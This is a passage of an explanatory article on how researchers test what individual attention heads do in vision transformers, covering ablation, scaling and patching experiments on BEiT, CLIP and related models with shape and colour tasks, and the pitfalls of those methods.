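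Copying a head's output does not show where the head got its information. An earlier head may have worked out the colour, with this one only passing it on. Copying whole tokens instead shows at which layer and position the model holds the colour, but it does not identify the head responsible, because each token combines the output of all earlier layers.

### Filling in a dart

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, used scaling to test BEiT's preference for convex shapes. They drew 10,000 black darts on white, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles. A dart is a four-sided arrowhead shape with a notch in its back. Filling the notch turns it into a triangle, which is convex because it has no inward corner. They hid the patches over the notch and had BEiT predict them. BEiT chooses a code from its visual vocabulary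 for each hidden patch, so black codes complete the triangle and white codes keep the notch.

BEiT usually completed the triangle. To trace this preference, Arnold and Gröbner projected each head's output onto the codes and subtracted the score for white from the score for black. The difference is the head's direct effect, the part that reaches the prediction without passing through later layers. The total stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then moved towards black in the last layer, where it also varied widely between images. Layer 0 head 9 consistently favoured black, though too weakly to decide the outcome. Layer 9 head 6 favoured white.

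Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of layer 0 head 9 by 0.3. BEiT's probabilities for the hidden patches, which had been closer to the triangle than to the dart, were now closer to the dart. The reconstructed examples changed from a solid triangle to a figure with a notch. They do not report the percentage of images in which the completion changed.

The head's direct effect was small, so losing 70 per cent of it could hardly have changed the completion by itself. Most of the shift must have come through later layers, which received altered tokens. The whole shift is a causal effect, so measuring only direct effects would have understated it.

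It is much less certain that the head has anything to do with convexity. A head in layer 0 receives tokens that have not yet exchanged information, so it has little information about the shape of the whole figure. It may pass darkness from the visible parts of the dart to the hidden patches between them. Weakening it would then make white more likely in any gap. The convex completion was always black and the concave one always white, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

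Two further drawings could help test what the head does. One is a plain triangle with hidden patches in its middle. If scaling the head to 0.3 produces a white hole there, the effect is not specific to notches. The other is a white dart on black. If the head passes on darkness, weakening it should favour the triangle instead of the notch.

Arnold and Gröbner tested several heads at 41 values of α each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but published the result for only one head at one reduced setting. Without the other results, readers can't tell whether changing any other head in layer 0 would have had the same effect, or whether the shift grows steadily as α falls. They acknowledge that they studied one architecture with synthetic images, yet conclude that identifiable heads causally govern visual organisation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that weakening layer 0 head 9 in this BEiT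 makes the concave completion more likely for these darts.

### Same or different

Lepori and colleagues did the most thorough study of this kind using pairs of coloured shapes. They fine-tuned several ViTs on two tasks, with 6,400 training images for each. In the discrimination task, each image has two objects, and the right answer is "same" only if they match in both colour and shape. In the relational task, each image has two pairs of objects, one of which is always in the top left corner. The right answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A pair of red circles and a pair of blue squares therefore count as "same", although the pairs differ in both colour and shape.

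They also tested the discrimination models, without further training, on 1,024 realistic renderings of objects on a table. Guessing would give 50 per cent on all three tests:

| Model before fine-tuning | Discrimination | Relational task | Realistic renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-supervised | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
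| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| Untrained | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

In CLIP, attention moved outwards with depth. In the relational model, attention within an object peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5. Attention between the pairs peaked next, and attention to the background peaked last. A person might solve the task in the same order, by identifying each object, comparing the objects in each pair, then comparing the pairs. DINO showed no such order on the relational task, as its heads for attention within objects and beyond them were mixed throughout the layers.

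DINO still answered 87.7 per cent of the relational images correctly, so a model can do fairly well without the ordered stages. The attention patterns alone don't show that CLIP needs those stages.

Lepori and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training networks from random weights with an added reward for attending in CLIP's order. These networks saw only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. On the discrimination task, the reward raised test accuracy from 76.5 to 93.9 per cent. On the relational task, it did not help by itself, and accuracy was 50.1 per cent. Adding a second reward, for keeping colour and shape in separate parts of each token, raised accuracy to 94.1 per cent (an appendix gives 91.4). When they left out only the part of the first reward that concerned attention between the objects of a pair, accuracy fell to 49.9 per cent. These results show that attending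 in this order helps a network learn the task, but not that fine-tuned CLIP depends on it.

### Changing colour without changing shape

The same researchers also copied colour and shape separately from one image to another. A typical test of colour works like this:

1. The model processes a picture of a red circle and a blue circle, and answers "different".
2. It processes a second picture, also "different", that contains a blue object.
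3. The researchers copy only the colour part of the blue object's tokens into the tokens of the red circle.
4. If the model now answers "same", it has used the copied colour.

Copying the second picture's answer could not produce this result, because that answer was also "different". Nobody knows in advance which part of a token holds colour, so the researchers used a method called distributed alignment search to learn it from 2,000 pairs of pictures, then tested it on pairs from separate images.

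In CLIP's early layers, the researchers could change either property without disturbing the other. From layer 5 on, success fell to chance or below. Results were similar in DINOv2 and weaker in the other models. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the second picture, which changed the answer no more often than chance. The control matters because critics have argued that the search is flexible enough to find directions that force the desired answer even if the model does not normally use them.

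The relational task showed clearly that a model can hold information it does not use. From layer 5 to the end of CLIP, a linear probe classified pairs of objects as matching or different almost perfectly. Lepori and colleagues took the probe's direction for "different" and added it to the tokens of a matching pair. Adding it at layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as different, but adding it in deeper layers did not, although the probe was still accurate there. Adding the direction for the pair's actual relation had little effect. Someone relying on the probe alone would have concluded that the object tokens mattered just as much in the last layer.

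These experiments all changed the tokens of whole objects. They show that CLIP uses colour and shape in its early layers, but not which heads put the information there or which heads compare it. The obvious next experiment would be to copy single heads' outputs between the same pictures.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, copied head outputs in the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, using displays of coloured shapes. They found some heads that work out an object's position and others that use the position to retrieve its colour. Swapping the position information of two objects made the model name the other object's colour with 93 to 99 per cent success. They copied the outputs at the last word of the prompt, so these heads are in the language model, not the vision encoder.

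### When other heads compensate

Suppose two heads both pass on colour and the model needs only one of them. Removing either leaves accuracy at 98 per cent, but removing both lowers it to 60. A researcher who tests one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can remove heads in pairs and compare the joint drop in accuracy with the sum of the separate drops. Here the joint drop is 38 points and the sum is zero, so the heads can replace each other. If removing either head lowered accuracy by 20 points and removing both also lowered it by 20, the heads would more likely form a chain, with one passing information to the other.

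If a colour head is removed, many other heads may be able to take over its work. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* gives a short description of each of the 48 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-B/16, and at least 12 of the descriptions mention vivid or contrasting colours. Similar descriptions do not prove that the heads do the same work, but it would not be surprising if removing one changed nothing.

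The 144 single-head ablations in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* are consistent with this. The model had to find the image that matches a caption, and its score was the average of three recall rates, which measure how often the right image is among the first one, five or ten results. The intact model scored 79.9. In the first six layers, 65 of the 72 ablations changed the score by 0.3 points or less. The worst ablation in the whole model lowered the score by 3.7 points. Ablating heads one at a time cannot show whether most heads hardly matter for this task or whether other heads make up for the missing one.

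When a head is removed, other heads can make up for the loss in two ways. They may already have been supplying the same information, or later heads may change their output in response. Comparing the later heads' outputs before and after the removal distinguishes the two cases, because those outputs change to restore what was lost only in the second.

Even the interaction between two heads may vary between images. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examined how pairs of heads jointly affect classification in an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. In all four classes shown, the main pattern of joint contributions changed sign from image to image. An average over images could therefore be close to zero even if the heads interact strongly in each one. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), on video transformers, notes that a head's measured importance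 does not always predict the effect of removing it, and that the head's role depends on other heads.

### When the change creates an unfamiliar state

Replacing a head's output with its average may introduce a value the head never produces. If the output along one direction is +1 for every red circle and −1 for every blue one, the average is 0. The later layers never receive a 0 from any drawing in the set, and they may respond to it in a way unrelated to the missing colour information. Accuracy could then fall even if the model does not normally use the head's output. Using the output from another randomly chosen drawing avoids impossible values, although the combination with the rest of the picture can still be unusual.

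Lepori and colleagues gave two objects new, identical colour vectors, which should have made the model treat them as the same colour. The intervention worked well when the new vector was the sum of two real ones, less well when it was their average, and not at all when it was random. Copying real colours had changed the model's answers, so the failure with random vectors can't mean that the model ignores the colour part of the token. A failed intervention may therefore only show that the inserted vector was too unlike the ones the model normally processes.

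The word "ablation" can also cover quite different changes. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* multiplied the attention weights on all image patches by 0.1, then rescaled each row to sum to 1, rather than replacing the heads' outputs. If the class token had 20 per cent of the attention before, it has about 71 per cent afterwards, because 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) is 0.71. The head still adds a vector to every token, but that vector now comes mostly from the class token. With a whole group of heads ablated, recall improved as the multiplier fell from 1 to 0.1, then declined as it fell further to 0.02, so testing only the strongest setting would have underestimated the benefit.

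### When a head does harm

Some ablations raise performance. These single-head tests used Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions. Its best score, 81.1, came from ablating layer 11 head 6, though luck probably contributed. The researchers then ablated all the heads whose individual removal had helped. On the images used to choose those heads, the score rose by 2.6 points, from 79.9 to 82.5. On separate test images it rose by 1.5 points, from 81.1 to 82.6, so the heads did hurt performance, but by less than the first set of images suggested.

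*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* reports a larger effect on Waterbirds, the photographs of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. It classes some heads as interfering because they respond to backgrounds unrelated to the object. Removing them from a ViT-B/16 raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.0 to 60.1 per cent, about four standard deviations above the average for five random removals (49.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5). Average accuracy also rose, from 76.6 to 83.3 per cent.

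A head can detect a feature reliably and still reduce the model's accuracy. For example, a head that responds to blue may lower CLIP's score for "a red circle" when the circle lies on a blue background. Removing that head would raise accuracy on those pictures, so a researcher who counted only drops in accuracy as evidence of use would miss that the model was using it. A test of cause should therefore look for changes in either direction.

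Whether a head harms performance also depends on the images. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* used automatic searches to choose larger groups of heads to ablate, about 31 per cent of all heads in the base-size CLIP. Ablating heads chosen on photographs raised the share of captions for which the right image came first from 74.8 to about 77.4 per cent on other natural images. The share fell from 17.1 to about 14.5 per cent on pictures of program code, numbers and written Chinese, mostly on plain backgrounds. The closest test to drawn shapes used computer-rendered scenes of coloured cubes and other simple solids, where the retrieval score fell from 7.57 to 7.54 with one search method and to 7.27 with the other. CLIP scored so low on the last two sets even before ablation that they are a weak test of which heads matter, but they give no reason to expect that a head that harms answers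 about photographs will also harm answers about a red circle on grey.
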